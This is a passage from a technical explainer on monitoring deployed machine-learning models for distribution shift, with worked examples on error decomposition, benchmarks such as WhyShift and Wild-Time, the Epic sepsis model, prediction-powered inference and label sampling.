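The method then moves from the evaluation data to the deployment data in three steps. It changes the mix of inputs from p to s, then replaces the old error rate on each input with the new one, then changes the mix from s to q. The first and last steps measure the effect of the change in inputs, and the middle step measures the effect of the change in p(y|x).

Suppose deployment labels are available in the A/B example and show that the model still errs on 10% of A but now errs on 30% of B, up from 20%. On the deployment mix of 30% A and 70% B, its overall error is 24%, up from 15%. The formula gives a shared mix of 39% A and 61% B.

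| Mix of inputs | Error on A and B | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, 50% A | 10%, 20% | 15.0% | |
| Shared, 39% A | 10%, 20% | 16.1% | +1.1 from inputs |
| Shared, 39% A | 10%, 30% | 22.2% | +6.1 from p(y\|x) |
| Deployment, 30% A | 10%, 30% | 24.0% | +1.8 from inputs |

About two thirds of the 9-point rise comes from the change in p(y|x). The exact share depends on which mix we use to measure it. The same change in error on B would account for 5 points on the evaluation mix and 7 on the deployment mix. Cai and colleagues report that their broad conclusions did not depend much on how they defined the shared distribution.

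For images or long records, a domain classifier supplies the weights. If the two datasets are the same size, each evaluation example gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment example gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from the evaluation set. A probability can't exceed 1, so no example can get the enormous weights that are a problem in importance weighting. The method still needs some overlap between the two datasets, and it needs enough deployment labels to measure the model's error, so it explains failures after the fact.

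Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to a satellite-image classifier's learned features to find out why domain-adversarial training had not helped. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 7.4 points between the old and new images, entirely because the mix of features changed. Domain-adversarial training barely reduced the total drop. With it, the mix of features accounted for only 1.7 points, but a changed relationship between features and answers, which unlabelled data can't reveal, accounted for another 5.3.

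### What dominates in tabular data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to many real shifts and built a benchmark called WhyShift. They used five tabular datasets on income, moving house, health insurance, taxi journeys and road accidents. Most of the shifts were between places, such as two US states.

Among 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in p(y|x) were the main cause in most. The paper reports the share as both 80% and 87%. The table gives seven examples, with R² in the last column. R² measures how closely a straight line fits a plot of many models' accuracies in the new setting against their accuracies in the old one. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

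| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Length of taxi journey, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
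| Public health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Importance weighting would have missed most of the performance drop in the first five rows, even with perfect weights. Agreement-on-the-line would probably have done poorly too, because it relies on accuracies following a line, and the fit is poor in most of the rows where p(y|x) dominates.

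The row that compares two years is more encouraging, because changes in the inputs caused most of that drop. Liu and colleagues found this pattern only in their data on shifts over time. A monitor usually follows one deployment through time, so its task may be easier than moving a model between states. But this evidence comes from a single insurance task.

Many of the 169 pairs also share a dataset, so they provide far fewer than 169 independent pieces of evidence. The count covers only large drops, so it doesn't measure how often shifts in general change p(y|x). Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be rarer in images and text, where a person usually works out the correct answer from the input itself, but they did not test this. A pathologist judges a patch from the same image the model receives, whereas a census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income.

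A benchmark can hide a monitor's failure to detect changes in p(y|x) if it contains few of them. Liu and colleagues took several widely used tabular datasets, trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. It did almost as well as the best model trained on the smallest group, which suggests that p(y|x) differed little between the two groups.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. It found that changes in p(y|x) were still the most common kind of shift, and that training methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

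### How accuracy changes over years

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studied drift over longer periods by training models on older data and testing them on newer data. The table compares accuracy on held-out examples from the training years with accuracy in later years. For predicting deaths in hospital, it gives the AUC instead, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who died higher than a random patient who survived.

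| Task | Years covered | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of a scientific preprint from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

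The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but these six drops average 11.5 points. Even the lower figure is weak evidence of how fast models usually decay, because Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if performance fell substantially. The hospital records that Nguyen and colleagues used to test D3M also drifted for years, but their model for predicting deaths hardly got worse.

A model's performance can decline and then recover as the data drifts. The yearbook models did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on photos from 1981 to 1986, although the later photos were further from the training years. A team that extrapolated from the first ten years of decline would have wrongly predicted a failure. None of the 13 training methods that Yao and colleagues compared was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

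Wild-Time doesn't divide its drops into inputs and p(y|x), so we have to consider separately how each kind of drift affects a monitor.

### New kinds of input

Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. Its accuracy fell by 17.4 points. Their decomposition of the drop attributed 17.2 points to people who were rare or absent in the training data, and none to a change in p(y|x).

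A domain classifier would detect this change immediately, and age was indeed its most important feature. Estimating the size of the failure is much harder. If the evaluation data also stopped at age 25, it would contain no older people to reweight, and a confidence-based estimate would depend on how a model trained mostly on students behaved on pensioners.

In a milder version, the training data included all ages but had too many young people. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and changes in p(y|x) again explained almost none of the drop. Reweighting the existing data and retraining raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Although p(y|x) stayed nearly the same in both versions, the earlier one lacked the overlap between training and deployment data that reweighting needs.

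### Hidden variables

A change in the inputs can become a change in p(y|x) if the data leave out an important variable. Write u for the missing variable. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) · p(u|x)

Suppose that among people with identical census records, 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates have jobs. In a state where a quarter of these people are graduates, 65% have jobs. In a state where three quarters are graduates, 75% do. Each group's employment rate is the same in both states, so covariate shift would hold if the records included education. Because they don't, the same record goes with a different employment rate in each state, and the assumption fails.

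Cai and colleagues created this situation with real census data. They trained a model in West Virginia without education as a feature, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the change in p(y|x) accounted for 6.3 points of the fall. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

Within Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues' income model did worst on educated people in jobs such as management, law and teaching. They guessed that language mattered, so they added a measure of English proficiency from the original census survey. This reduced the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota, so choosing it required knowing where the model would be deployed.

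None of the unlabelled methods can account for a variable that nobody recorded. A team can improve its chances of detecting failures by recording more about each input than the model uses. If the logs include the hidden variable, a change in it becomes an ordinary change in inputs. A shift test can then detect the change and importance weights can correct for it, provided the evaluation examples have the same extra fields.

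### Changed definitions of the right answer

Sometimes the correct label for an input changes because people start using a different rule. Yao and colleagues give an example from the preprint titles. The phrase "neural network attack" was once typical of computer security papers and later became more common in machine learning. The same title could therefore belong in a different category a few years later.

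This is concept shift, so a monitor without labels can't detect it if the titles stay the same. If the titles also change, a shift test might raise an alarm, but for a reason unrelated to the new rule.

Changes to label definitions are usually documented, so a team can watch for a revised clinical guideline, a new set of categories or new instructions to annotators. A new definition can also distort monitoring that uses labels. If a hospital starts recording milder cases as positive, the measured error rate can jump even though neither the patients nor the model has changed. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which definition the model's users need.

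### Decisions that alter later data

Most deployed models are meant to influence decisions, and those decisions affect later data. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. If staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases, only 20 deteriorate. The model then appears to have been right about 20% of its flags instead of 40%. A team that retrained on these records would teach the model that some patients who need treatment are safe.

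The model's alerts can change its inputs too. A flagged patient gets more tests, which are in the record when the model runs again an hour later. The new records differ from the evaluation data because the model is working as intended, so a shift test may raise a false alarm. If the model treats a test order as a sign of illness, its own alert can also make it more confident. A monitor that estimates accuracy from confidence would then raise its estimate because of the model's own alert.

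A blood test that a doctor ordered on suspicion means something different from one ordered because of the model's alert. If the two records are identical, they get the same importance weight, so weighting can't correct for the difference. To separate them, a team needs a record of what the model recommended and what staff did, and preferably a comparison period in which the model ran without showing its alerts.

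### Faults in the data pipeline

The inputs can also change because software has recorded them wrongly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person's true features, X, from the recorded features that reach the model, X\*. A fault in the pipeline alters X\* but not X, unlike a change in the population, which alters X.

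The main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When people listen less, they become more likely to leave. But a failed join, in which the software can't match users to their listening history, fills in the same low figures for people who are still listening.

Suppose 10% of users in the evaluation data are inactive, and 60% of inactive users and 10% of active users leave. The model predicts that every inactive user will leave and every active user will stay, so its error is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%. In deployment, 55% of users appear inactive.

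If the users really have become inactive, and they leave as often as inactive users did before, the error is 0.55 × 40% + 0.45 × 10% = 26.5%. Importance weighting gives exactly this figure. But if the join has failed for half of the active users, 45% of all users are active people with a false zero, and the model is wrong about 90% of them:

0.10 × 40% + 0.45 × 90% + 0.45 × 10% = 49%

Importance weighting still gives 26.5%, because the recorded inputs are the same in both cases.

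Leest and colleagues ran this comparison on real subscription data, measuring how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score. Optimal transport, the third method in the table, pairs each deployment input with a labelled example and gives it that example's label. This assumes that only the records have changed, not the people.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
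|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only under the change it assumes. When both changes occurred at once, keeping the old evaluation score would have worked better than using either method.

The paper's solution uses the logs that data pipelines already keep. A log can show a failed join, the age of a stored summary, or the software version that processed a record. The team reproduces the fault on its labelled evaluation data, for instance by blanking the same fields at the same rate, and runs the model on the damaged records. It then reweights the examples to match the new population, using only fields that the fault didn't touch. The paper covers missing fields, failed joins, out-of-date summaries, delayed event streams, changed lookup tables and software updates.

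For missing data in the subscription task, accuracy estimates that assumed no change were off by 13.5 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 3.0 for the combined method. Leest and colleagues also used twelve datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a collection of 15 prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. On those datasets, the errors were 3.4 points for assuming no change, 2.6 for importance weighting and 1.7 for the combined method. The combined method was usually the best, though assuming no change did better on some measures for predicting loan defaults.

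The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. In a twelve-week simulation of the subscription service, one failed join affected many users, but fixing it would have helped little. A changed table of payment types mattered more that week. An alarm that ranked faults by how much data they affected could have sent engineers to the wrong fault.

Leest and colleagues introduced the faults behind these results themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method information about them. Estimates got worse when they withheld information about some of the faults. In the twelve-week simulation, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. That fall was already in the original data, and nobody has established its cause.

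Real datasets may contain pipeline changes that researchers mistake for drift. Wild-Time's hospital tasks use ICD-9 codes for diagnoses and treatments. US hospitals switched to the newer ICD-10 codes in October 2015, during the benchmark's test period. Some of the apparent decay in model performance may therefore come from the change in how hospitals recorded illness.

### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these problems appear together in the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff at hundreds of US hospitals about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In an external validation (a test by people who had not built the model), Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that it performed "substantially worse" than its maker, the patient-records software company Epic, had claimed. A later study of two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis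 predictive model*, concluded that the first version's alerts did not reach meaningful sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model catches).

Unlabelled data could have shown that the patients had changed. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Counting alerts requires no labels, and *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted those issued before and during the pandemic. But a count can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. The study notes that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care, which means many of the alerts may have been correct, even if there were more than staff could handle.

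*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Unlabelled records could show that patients differed between systems, but would not reliably predict which system would have the lowest AUC.

The input data do not show how sepsis was defined. The county study used the Sepsis-3 definition and calculated organ damage from electronic records. According to the study, some patients may have been misclassified because it is unclear when sepsis begins. If a vendor and a hospital define sepsis differently, the same alert can be correct under one definition and wrong under the other.

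The alerts were active throughout the county study, and they may have encouraged doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures. Those orders may then have influenced the model's score. This feedback would be partly visible in hospital logs, which could show a rise in orders after alerts, but not how accurate the scores would have been without the alerts.

The way a model is scored can hide failures even without drift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the second version on the same patients per hospital stay and per prediction. When scored once per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When each prediction was scored separately, the AUC was 0.62 and only about 4% of alerts were correct. Nurses respond to individual alerts, so the per-prediction result is closer to what they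 experience. A monitor that compares deployment with the per-stay evaluation would detect no problem even if its estimates were perfect.

### Following gradual drift

When drift is slow, each batch of inputs resembles the one before. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies when a model can use this similarity to adapt without labels. In gradual self-training, the model labels the newest batch itself, retrains on those labels and repeats the process with the next batch.

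Suppose each input is a number. At release, the "no" cases lie between −1.5 and −0.5 and the "yes" cases between 0.5 and 1.5. The model answers "yes" to inputs above 0. Both ranges move up by 0.4 every month.

After one month, the "no" cases lie between −1.1 and −0.1 and the "yes" cases between 0.9 and 1.9. The old boundary still separates them correctly. Retraining moves the boundary to 0.4, the middle of the gap, where it will still separate the cases after the next shift. After five months the boundary is at 2.0 and the model has made no mistakes.

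A model that kept its threshold at 0 would by then answer yes to everything and be wrong half the time. Self-training on the fifth month alone wouldn't help, because every label it produced would be yes. With data from the intermediate months, the model can follow the drift even though p(y|x) changes, so that an input of 1 is a "yes" at release and a "no" five months later.

This is consistent with the result that unlabelled data can't identify the error rate without assumptions. The assumptions here are that the two classes stay apart, that each step is small compared with the gap between them, and that no class overtakes another between batches. Kumar, Ma and Liang also assume that the class proportions stay the same. Their upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens the longer the model runs without labels.

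They also prove that retraining needs regularisation, a preference for simpler models or wider margins. In the example, any boundary between −0.1 and 0.9 fits the first month's labels, including the old boundary at 0. Without regularisation, the boundary could stay there until the "no" cases crossed it. The labels also have to be definite answers, because a model trained on its own probabilities already matches them perfectly and learns nothing.

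In their experiments, adapting the model step by step as the data drifted gave higher accuracy than adapting it directly to the final data, on gradually rotated digits and on yearbook portraits. The method fails if the data changes suddenly or has a gap. If the team in the example lost four months of inputs, the next batch would have moved by 2.0 at once, and the model would label every input "yes".

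### When continual adaptation collapses

Test-time adaptation updates a model during deployment, often after every batch of inputs. Many versions update the model to make its predictions more confident. This can help when inputs come from a new camera or contain a new kind of noise, because inputs near a decision boundary often fall clearly on one side once the model has adjusted.

But a model can also become confident by giving the same few answers to every input. An early mistake makes the next update slightly worse, and over a long deployment the errors can build up until the model is useless, which researchers call collapse.

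Press and colleagues tested for collapse in *RDumb* (2023), using a very long sequence of images whose corruptions changed continually. All but one of the leading adaptation methods, including some designed to avoid collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Simply resetting the adapting model to its original state at regular intervals worked as well as or better than the more elaborate methods.

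Collapse would defeat a monitor based on confidence. Suppose the tumour classifier ends up calling every patch a tumour with 99% confidence. The accuracy estimate from average confidence is then 99%, and almost no patches fall below ATC's threshold, although the model is wrong on half of all patches. A team could catch this failure by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and checking how often the current model disagrees with it, or by noticing that the current model no longer predicts "healthy".

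### Monitors that learn to accept a failure

A monitor that adapts can have a similar problem. Teams often update a monitor's baseline, for example by comparing each week with the week before, so that harmless drift doesn't raise alarms.

Suppose that type A falls from 50% to 30% of inputs over 20 weeks, one point a week, and the monitor compares each week's 1,000 inputs with the previous week's. The weekly change is less than half the size of the usual random variation between two weeks, so a test at the 5% level has about a 7% chance of raising an alarm in the first week, barely more than if nothing had changed. A test against the original evaluation data would almost certainly detect the full 20-point change.

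If a team retrains a checking model on the deployed model's answers, the two will agree more and more, whether or not the deployed model is right. Recalibrating confidence on outcomes that the deployed model has influenced can also build the effects of its decisions into the baseline.

Keeping the original baseline avoids this but brings back the false alarms. A team can run both tests, using the moving baseline to find sudden faults and the fixed one to decide when the old evaluation no longer applies. Resetting a monitor after an alarm should then require some evidence that the model still works, which only labels can provide.

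### Which error to expect

The table gives the most likely error for each combination of drift and method. The entries are judgments based on how the methods work, since no study has measured all the combinations. "Sound" means the method should work if there are enough data and its other assumptions hold. The checking model is trained with aligned features, and the disagreement search trains critics, as Detectron does.

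| Type of drift | Input shift test | Importance weighting | Confidence or ATC | Checking model | Disagreement search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs, harmless new mix | False alarm | Sound | Sound if calibration holds | False alarm if class proportions change | False alarm |
| Familiar inputs, more hard ones | Sound, but gives no error rate | Sound | Sound if calibration holds | Either error if class proportions change | Missed failure if the critics can't disagree on the hard inputs |
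| New kinds of input | False alarm if the model copes | Missed failure | Missed failure if the model is confident | Either error | False alarm if the model copes |
| Hidden variable or new definition, same recorded inputs | Missed failure | Missed failure | Missed failure | Missed failure | Missed failure |
| Decisions that alter later inputs | False alarm | Either error | Missed failure if alerts raise confidence | Either error | Either error |
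| Pipeline fault that produces familiar values | False alarm if the model ignores the field | Either error | Missed failure | Either error | Missed failure |
| Slow harmful drift, baseline updated each week | Missed failure | Missed failure if the new baseline has no new labels | Missed failure if the threshold is reset to the old error rate | Missed failure if it learns from the deployed model | Missed failure |

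## Checking the estimates with a few labels

Labelling a random sample of deployment inputs can reveal failures that all the methods so far miss. The model's error rate on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its deployment error under any kind of shift, including concept shift.

### What a random sample settles

With n random labels and a true error rate e, the standard error of the estimated error rate is √[e(1 − e)/n]. For 200 labels and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, and a margin of ±1 point takes about 3,500.

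Large failures can be detected with few labels. The standard tumour classifier's error rose from 6.8% in its original hospitals to 29.7% in the fifth. If a pathologist labelled 50 random patches and raised an alarm at eight or more errors, the false alarm rate would be about 2% and the detection rate 99%.

Labels can also test an assumption. In the A/B example, the model's overall error rate is 17% under covariate shift and 13% under label shift. Telling the two apart takes about 860 labels on randomly chosen inputs if the test has to be right 95% of the time in either case. The error rates differ much more on type A, at 10% under covariate shift and 27% under label shift, so about 50 labels on randomly chosen type A inputs would separate the two nearly as reliably.

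Checking for rare failures takes far more labels. If the failure rate is e, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random cases is (1 − e)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when e is 0.1%. So a team that finds none can only say, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean about a thousand failures a day in a system that handles a million inputs a day.

These figures assume independent cases. Suppose the 200 labelled patches come from ten slides, 20 from each, and the model's errors on two patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the measured error rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the 200 labels give about as much precision as 69 independent ones.

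### Using the labels to correct an unlabelled estimate

A team with 200 labels usually has thousands of unlabelled inputs as well, and perhaps a checking model that flags likely errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of data. Write ℓ for the model's actual error on an input (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and g(x) for the predicted error, which could be 1 when a checking model disagrees and 0 when it agrees. Then

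average of ℓ = average of g + average of (ℓ − g)

The first term on the right needs no labels, so the team estimates it from N unlabelled inputs. The second is the correction, which the team estimates from n labelled ones:

estimated error = (1/N) · Σ g(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ [ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]

The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, because whatever g adds on average in the first term, it takes away in the second. Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. Its standard error is

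√[variance of (ℓ − g)/n + variance of g/N]

Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 10% of inputs. A checking model flags 6% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, so the unlabelled estimate is 4 points too low. Among 200 random labelled inputs, the deployed model is wrong on 17. The checking model flags 8 of those errors and one correct answer, for a total of 9 flags. The correction is the number of errors minus the number of flags, divided by the sample size, which is (17 − 9)/200 = 4 points. The corrected estimate is 6% + 4% = 10%.

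The labels alone would have given an error rate of 17/200 = 8.5%. This sample happened to contain few errors, since the checking model flagged 4.5% of it but 6% of the larger set. With the flags included, the 95% interval runs from 6.9% to 13.1%, compared with 4.6% to 12.4% from the labels alone.

The labelled inputs must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so old evaluation labels don't qualify, however many there are. The checking model also must not have been trained on the labels used to correct it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version for teams that have to train their predictor on the same few labels. It trains on part of the labelled data, corrects on the rest and rotates the parts.

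### When the gain vanishes

The predictions help only if ℓ − g varies less than ℓ. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of inputs over the whole deployment, and the checking model flags half of these errors, plus another 1% of all inputs where the model was right. With 200 labels, the flags then reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.7, about what 300 labels alone would give. If the checking model instead flagged 6% of inputs at random, the standard error would rise to 2.7 points, worse than ignoring the flags.

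If the checking model never disagrees, as in the example with a much darker stain, g is always zero and the estimate is the labelled average. The team gains no precision, but it learns that half the answers are wrong.

To protect against bad predictions, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply g by a number λ in both terms. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The best value is

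λ = covariance of ℓ and g / [(1 + n/N) · variance of g]

which is 0.76 for the useful checking model and 0 for the random one.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, with the best λ and plenty of unlabelled inputs, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between actual and predicted errors. The useful checking model has a ρ² of 0.38, so using it cuts the labels needed by about 38%. The reduction is smaller when errors are rare. If the deployed model erred on only 1% of inputs, and the checking model still caught half the errors and raised false flags at the same rate, ρ² would be 0.15.

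The *PPI++* paper's claim that its intervals always improve on those from labels alone holds in the limit of many labels. With only a few labels, a team may estimate λ badly, which adds noise. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Mani, Xu and colleagues work out the exact effect of estimating λ. For normally distributed data, the method beats the plain average only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. Errors are yes-or-no, so these figures are only a guide here, though the paper's general formulas cover that case. The paper also finds that using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the error biases the result and tends to make the intervals too narrow.

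The correction also works in sequential tests. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* presents a monitor that limits false alarms without assuming anything about the accuracy of the predicted labels. In one experiment, photographs gradually became noisier, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only the labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor using no labels never raised one. Most of the benefit over unlabelled monitoring therefore came from the single label per step, and adding the 15 unlabelled images brought the alarm about 40 steps earlier. The experiments allowed a false alarm rate of 25%, which many teams would find too high.

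### Choosing which inputs to label

Active testing labels the most informative inputs. However, *Active Testing* (2021) explains that labelling the inputs a model is least sure about tends to overestimate its error, because those inputs are harder than average.

Weights remove this bias. If input i has probability πᵢ of being in the labelled sample, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled inputs

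Each input contributes ℓᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is ℓᵢ, the same as if the team had labelled everything. This requires every input to have some chance of being selected.

Suppose a model is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 inputs and wrong on 40% of them, and wrong on 2.5% of the other 8,000. Its overall error is 10%. A team labels 80 of the unsure inputs and 120 of the others, choosing at random within each group, and finds 32 errors and 3 errors. The raw error in the sample is 35/200 = 17.5%. But each unsure input stands for 25 like it, and each of the others for about 67:

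(32 × 25 + 3 × 66.7)/10,000 = (800 + 200)/10,000 = 10%

The standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for a plain random sample of 200. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, gives the best split. Each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, which here means labelling 88 unsure inputs and 112 others.

The weights can make the estimate unreliable when they depend on a bad guess about where the errors are. If an input with a 0.1% chance of selection is selected and the model is wrong on it, that one mistake adds 10 points to the estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* when they adapted an earlier method to models that write out their answers. The method uses a second, cheaper model to guess how hard each question is, and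 weights each question separately. It did no better than random sampling, because the cheaper model was often confident on questions that were hard for the tested model.

Their own method weights by group. It asks the cheaper model each question ten times and divides the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. It then samples somewhat more from the groups whose answers agree less. The highest sampling rate is at most 1.67 times the lowest, apart from rounding, so no single label can dominate the estimate. The table gives the number of labels needed for the same precision.

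| Test questions | Random sampling | Grouped sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| General academic knowledge | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| Harder questions, mostly scientific | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| Questions about images | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving of 22.9% is useful when each label needs an expert, but it won't make an unaffordable audit affordable. In a further test, allocating labels with perfect knowledge of how errors vary within each group did only slightly better, so a larger saving would need better groups. All the questions came from fixed benchmarks rather than drifting deployments, and a program could check their answers.

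Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that the guiding model can be smaller than the tested model and needs no retraining as labels arrive, which saves compute. They also show how to use a single run to estimate how far off its result is likely to be.

### When no labels can be had

A team with no deployment labels can still report how its estimate depends on the assumption behind it. The theorem from Garg and colleagues requires assumptions that fix p(y|x), while sensitivity analysis only assumes a limit on how much p(y|x) can change. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on replacing consumer panels with language models, lets the average outcome for any input change by at most Γ and calculates the most extreme results consistent with that limit.

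In the A/B example, if the chance of "yes" can move by up to Γ for each type, so can the error on each type, as long as it stays between 0% and 100%. The highest possible error for moderate Γ is

0.3 × (10% + Γ) + 0.7 × (20% + Γ) = 17% + Γ

and the lowest is 17% − Γ until type A's error reaches zero.

| Largest allowed change in p(y\|x) | Possible deployment error |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 17% |
| 2 points | 15% to 19% |
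| 5 points | 12% to 22% |
| 10 points | 7% to 27% |
| 20 points | 0% to 37% |
| 50 points | 0% to 67% |
| 90 points | 0% to 100% |

The range quickly becomes too wide to act on as Γ grows. Once Γ is above 2 points, the team can no longer say that the model has got worse than its original 15%. Label shift changes the chance of "yes" by 17 points for type A, so a range that allows for it runs from about 2% to 34%.

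Working backwards from a decision is often more useful. If the team would withdraw the model at 20% error, the 17% estimate supports keeping it only if p(y|x) has changed by no more than 3 points. A clinician may be able to judge whether a change of that size is plausible, even if she couldn't estimate the error rate.

Choosing Γ is the weak point. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* suggests using the size of the covariate shift as a guide, citing a 2025 result by Jin and others that concept shift is typically no larger. That seems risky for monitoring, since a new definition can change the correct answers without changing the inputs. Labels from earlier periods are probably a better guide, since they show how much the error on each kind of input has changed before.

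*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a related method that can be run before release. It estimates the worst average loss that a shift could cause, with a confidence interval, but the user has to choose the kind and size of the shift.

### Labels that arrive late

Many deployments eventually produce labels. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a loan default appears months after the decision to lend, as Leest and colleagues note. If the delay doesn't depend on the model's answer or the correct one, the labelled cases are still a fair sample, but the estimate describes the past. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this harmless delay from cases where the decision or the label affects what the team sees.

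Even if a delay in getting labels is otherwise harmless, it can be too long for an alarm to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm for a fall in precision (the share of positive answers that are right) in a simulated mental-health classifier. The alarm fired soon after performance fell when labels were instant, but never fired during the simulation when they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic. Tests on the three most influential inputs found no significant change either. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for the missing labels, because estimates based on it typically overstate performance when the right answers have changed, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

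How long a label takes to arrive often depends on what the label is. Suppose a model approves 1,000 loans, of which 100 will default within a year, 25 of them in the first three months. No borrower can finish repaying before the year ends. After three months, the only loans with known outcomes are the 25 defaults, so counting only those loans gives an error rate of 100%. Counting the other 975 as repaid gives 2.5%. The true rate is 10%. The team can avoid both mistakes by comparing groups of loans at the same age, for example by comparing the three-month default rate for this spring's loans with the rate for last spring's.

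### Labels that only some cases receive

Other labels never arrive, because an earlier decision determines which cases get one. A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Machine-learning researchers call these selective labels, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects them with verification bias, which medical statisticians have studied since at least 1983.

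Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Doctors give a definitive test to everyone the model flags and to a tenth of the others.

| | Has the disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all tested | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged, tested | 2 | 81 |
| Not flagged, not tested | 18 | 729 |

Estimates based only on patients with test results are too high for both the share of sick patients the model catches and its error rate. The model catches 80% of all sick patients, but among those with test results it appears to catch 80 of 82, or 98%. Its true error rate is 110/1,000 = 11%, but among tested patients it is 92/253 = 36%.

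If doctors chose the tenth at random, weighting corrects the estimate. Each tested patient in that group counts as ten, which gives about 20 missed cases and an error of 11%. But doctors usually test the patients they are worried about. If their 83 tests found 10 of the 20 missed cases, the same weights would give an estimate of 100 missed cases and an error of 19%.

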